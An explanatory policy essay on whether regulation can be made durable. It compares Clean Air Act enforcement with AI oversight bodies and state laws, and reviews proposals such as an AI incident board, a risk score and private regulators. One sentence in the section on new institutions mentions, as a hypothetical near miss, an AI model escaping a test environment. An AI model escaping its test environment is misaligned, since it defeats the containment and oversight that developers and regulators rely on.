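The US Senate passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 by 73 votes to 0, a few months after about 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day. The law did not depend on that level of public interest lasting, because it set deadlines and let any citizen sue a polluter for breaking the rules or the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to carry out a specific duty. In 1977 Congress also required the EPA to review its main air quality standards every five years.

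Deadlines and lawsuits work better together than either would alone. The EPA revised its limits on airborne particles in 1987, then missed the deadline for its next review. The American Lung Association, a health charity with good lawyers, sued. A judge set a timetable, and in 1997 the agency issued the first national limits on fine particles, which penetrate deep into the lungs. The charity had enforced a schedule that very few members of the public knew about. Combined emissions of six common pollutants fell by 78% between 1970 and 2023, though cleaner technology and the decline of some heavy industries also contributed.

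The law has had serious setbacks since 2025:

- In 2025 the EPA invited companies to apply by email for presidential exemptions from limits on toxic air pollution, and Trump exempted dozens of coal plants for two years.
- In June 2025 Trump signed resolutions of Congress that revoked California's permission to enforce its own stricter vehicle rules.
- That November the EPA asked a court to strike down the tighter limit on fine particles that it had issued in 2024.
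- In February 2026 it repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for federal limits on those gases from cars.

States and environmental groups have gone to court over several of these decisions. Citizen suits work best when an agency has neglected a clear duty. They are much weaker when a government openly changes the duty, because citizens can enforce only what the law still requires. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act gives citizens even that right, since both leave enforcement to the state attorney general.

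### How AI's overseers compare

| Body or law | Rests on a law? | Own money? | Required audits or reports | Likely defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Commerce Department's AI institute (US) | No | No | None | Safety groups, some developers |
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | No | No | None | Researchers, safety groups |
| EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Yes | No | Evaluations and incident reports for the riskiest models | Civil society groups |
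| SB 53 (California) | Yes | No | Safety protocols, incident reports within 15 days | Safety groups, state officials |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Yes | Partly | Safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Safety groups, state officials |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yes | No | Independent audits every year from 2028 | Safety groups, later perhaps auditors |
| White House accord | No | No | Outside auditors, hired by 31 December 2026 | The White House, some developers |

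The bodies with the most experience testing dangerous models have the weakest legal basis. A minister or a president could close either institute, or change its purpose again, without a vote in the legislature. The state laws would be harder to remove, but they mostly require companies to publish documents and report incidents. New York has taken a step toward separate funding by putting its AI office in a department that recovers most of its costs from the firms it regulates.

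The Illinois audits could matter more over time. If several firms build businesses around the yearly audits, they will have a reason to lobby against repeal. But they will also depend on AI developers for their income, so they may push harder to keep audits compulsory than to keep them strict.

A founding law would help the American institute, but its details would matter. *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, adambrown.info's notes on an essay by the political scientist Terry Moe, explains that an agency's opponents usually help to design it, and that they ask for procedures that let them appeal, delay and demand proof. A new AI regulator could therefore have a secure legal basis and still be unable to do much.

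### Proposals for new AI institutions

Some proposals would create an AI version of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The history of air safety suggests such a board should have its own investigators, a legal right to a company's records and models, and the power to make public recommendations that companies and regulators must answer by a deadline. It would have an advantage over the NTSB if it could also investigate near misses, such as an AI model escaping a test environment without harming anyone.

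Mehta proposes a reporting system that would operate before an accident occurs. Company staff, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous AI abilities or security failures to a government clearinghouse. To keep warnings from being ignored, the clearinghouse would pass each report to a specialist group that already had a response plan. The system would start as a voluntary pilot because no American agency yet has the power to require such reports.

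Mehta would also tie safeguards to a risk score, C × A × R, where C is the computing power behind a model, A is its autonomy and R is its reach. Both A and R run from 0 to 1. An invented model with C = 100, A = 0.5 and R = 0.2 would score 10. If its developer gave it to enough new users to raise R to 0.4, the score would double and the developer would have to strengthen its safeguards, without a new law. This is a sensible defence against drift, but the scheme measures autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models in the industry. As those advance, an older model's score falls even though the model is no safer.

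*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. Competition would reward better methods, and governments would audit the regulators and withdraw licences from those that failed. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the AI companies that would have to buy this oversight.

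*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a similar but optional scheme. A developer that accepted private certification would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that users cause with its models. The scheme would also regulate the whole company, because limits based on a single model quickly become outdated. For example, some thresholds based on training missed the first "reasoning" models, even though these were plainly among the most advanced.

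In Patashnik's terms, both schemes could build their own support. Private regulators would be a new industry with money at stake, and certified developers would not want to lose their legal protection. But everyone involved might be content with an undemanding test. Before 2008, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and the agencies gave top grades to many bad mortgage investments. Both schemes rely on the government to prevent this by checking the private bodies, but politicians could easily neglect such unglamorous work.

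### Should oversight be hard to remove?

Insulation reduces democratic control. Lewis points out that presidents and vice-presidents are the only American officials whom the whole country elects, and that each insulated agency narrows what an election can change. As a senator in 1938, Harry Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate waterways, arguing that transport "should be no political football". But as president he complained that transport policy had become fragmented and unresponsive, and he came to favour a single department under presidential control.

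This objection is serious for AI, where a regulator may have to balance safety against jobs, growth and military strength. Experts have no special right to settle such questions. But removing insulation gives voters control of these decisions only if they are paying attention. Otherwise, the decisions may in practice fall to whoever is still following the issue, which will often be the industry.

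A partial answer is to insulate the people who find the facts and leave the final decision with elected politicians. Air accident investigators work this way. A government could still release a model that its testers considered dangerous, but it would have to do so in public. The drawback is that elected politicians may ignore the facts for years, as the aviation agency ignored the warnings about helicopters.

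A different objection is that durable rules preserve mistakes. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that new technologies since the printing press have repeatedly caused alarm, which led to hasty laws. Lawmakers have to guess where the technology is going, large firms help to write the rules, and slow procedures make the rules hard to update. The paper proposes relying instead on general laws against fraud, negligence and other harms, which judges can apply to new cases.

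The $50 billion threshold for strict bank supervision and the 1,500-hour rule for co-pilots both support the worry about mistakes. General law is a less convincing substitute when the danger is catastrophic. A court can order compensation only after the harm has happened and someone has proved who caused it, and no developer could pay for millions of deaths.

Legislators can reduce the risk of preserving mistakes by setting the process in law and leaving the content open to revision. A law could require yearly tests, published results and a vote on any change, while experts revised the list of tests. The ozone treaty has worked roughly like this for decades. However, a body that can tighten rules quickly can usually loosen them quickly too, as the Federal Reserve did for mid-sized banks in 2019. A law could make loosening harder than tightening, but then bad rules would also be harder to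 remove.

### How AI could change the contest

AI may make it much less work to monitor regulators and companies. A small charity could use it to read every draft rule, budget table and incident report, and warn its members when an agency stopped inspecting. Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to build tools that automatically sample what a company's systems are doing, which would be closer to air sampling than to an annual inspection.

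If AI reduced the time needed to follow and defend safety rules, organised groups would benefit more than individuals. In the invented example of a safety rule worth $5 a year to each citizen, a letter that takes a dollar's worth of time is worthwhile only if it has at least a one-in-five chance of saving the rule. If AI cut that time to one cent's worth, the letter would need only a one-in-500 chance, but a single letter's chance is still far lower than that. The same reduction could let a charity with three employees watch fifty agencies instead of one.

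Companies can use the same tools to draft comments, find exceptions in a long rule, send every legislator a tailored argument, and pose as members of the public. In 2017, before chatbots could write convincing letters, about 18 million of the 22 million comments on a US proposal about internet regulation were fake, according to New York's attorney general. If officials stop trusting letters from citizens, citizens will lose one of the few easy ways they have to take part.

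It is hard to say whether overseers or developers will gain more. Monitoring is more expensive today, so it has more room to get cheaper. But developers will have the newest models first, and an overseer that relies on a model from a company it inspects will also need a way to check that model.

The speed at which AI changes may be a bigger difference than either. Dutch engineers can test a dyke every twelve years because the sea rises slowly, and the ozone treaty's four-year assessments were frequent enough for refrigerants. An AI system can change a lot in a few months. Overseers will need continuous monitoring and the authority to act quickly on what they find, and few of the bodies in these cases had both.
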